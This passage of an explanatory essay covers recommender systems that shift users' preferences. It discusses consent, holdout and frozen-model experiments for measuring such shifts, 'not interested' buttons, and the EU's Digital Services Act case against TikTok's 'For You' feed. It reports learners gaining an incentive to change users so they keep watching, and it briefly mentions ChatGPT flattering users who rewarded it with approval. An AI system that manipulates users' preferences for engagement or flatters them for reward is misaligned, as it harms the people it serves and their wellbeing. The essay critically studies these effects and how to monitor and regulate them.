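The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that a recommender might change people's meta-preferences first and then obtain their consent. They think this would be harder, since meta-preferences tend to be more stable, but nobody knows how much harder. A more immediate problem is that the system has to predict what a recommendation will do to someone before it can ask for consent, and the evidence from field experiments is too limited to support such predictions for one person and one video. Asking people about broad aims, such as watching less late at night,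 looks more practical.

### Checking from outside

All these remedies depend on knowing how users change, so a company needs a way to measure those changes. Dean and colleagues note that mathematical work on recommenders and their users has mostly been about predicting or controlling the effects, and that there is room for more work on monitoring them.

One tool is the holdout, a group of users from whom a company withholds a change for much longer than an ordinary A/B test lasts. Holdouts can reveal slow effects like those at Pandora, which took more than a year to develop. They can also be hard to justify, because withholding a protection to test it may leave users exposed to harm. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes a control group of about 10% of TikTok's users, from whom the company withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated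 exposure to harmful subjects. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, the group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His inclusion in the group doesn't show that the changes would have saved him.

An experiment can test the effect of continued learning by giving all users the same protections and varying only whether the model updates. A company could serve one group with a model that keeps learning, trained only on that group's feedback, and another group with a frozen copy. After some months, the company would switch both groups to the same recommender, as Google did with its adverts. If the first group still chose differently, continued learning had changed its users in a way the frozen copy had not. If that group also clicked more under the shared recommender, the learner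 would benefit from the change.

In this design, the frozen model goes stale, so its users may change simply because its suggestions are getting worse. The company could avoid this by keeping both models up to date and giving only one of them credit for later reward. Even then, a difference between the two groups of users might come from better service, so the company would have to look at what the long-horizon model had shown people.

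User controls are an easier check to implement, but they may not affect the incentive at all. A "not interested" button that only filters the next few videos doesn't change the reward, so the learner can later return to its earlier recommendations. Martin reports that the European Commission believes something like this happens on TikTok. In the Commission's view, the button stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

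### The Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling the user. Such a feed can adapt much less to one person, though its operator can still tune it for engagement.

Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring very large platforms to assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to systemic risks, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). These duties concern harm, whatever its source, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that training rewarded a system for changing users, which hardly anyone outside the company could do. But a platform could comply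 while its learner kept an incentive to change users in ways that nobody had classed as a risk.

The Commission brought its first case of this kind on 6 November 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed shows them, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that they had deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the harm came from repetition. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and had enough information without access to the exact algorithm.

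TikTok had itself identified part of the problem in its 2025 risk report, where it acknowledges that personalized recommendations may narrow what people see and that repeatedly viewing permitted videos can harm their well-being. Its main safeguard, "dispersion", avoids showing similar videos on such themes in a row. Isola finds that TikTok doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates. To support its claim that the remaining risk is only medium, TikTok cites removals of videos that break its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, although dispersion deals with videos that break no rules. It also measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by how their feeds change. These criticisms are strong because neither the number of removals nor the number of people using the tools could show whether users still get repeated videos on the same theme.

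The Commission also wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as viewing time. This demand would change the learner's incentive more than any of the others, because holding someone's attention would no longer count in a video's favour. It should help people who keep watching things they would rather avoid. But Ashton and Franklin caution that people do not always report their preferences accurately and that the wording of a question can sway them. Explicit approval can also reward the wrong behaviour, as seems to have happened when users gave ChatGPT's flattery a thumbs-up. The Commission's more modest KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

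None of this has yet forced a change to TikTok's feed. The company called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok can still contest them, but if the European Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its global annual revenue. In February the Commission had already taken the preliminary view, in separate findings on addictive design, that TikTok should adapt its recommender. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November findings as the fifth preliminary set against the company and complains that no far-reaching consequences have yet followed, although the Commission could already intervene. The case that has come closest to a settled result concerned advertising transparency, which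 TikTok resolved with binding commitments in December 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*.
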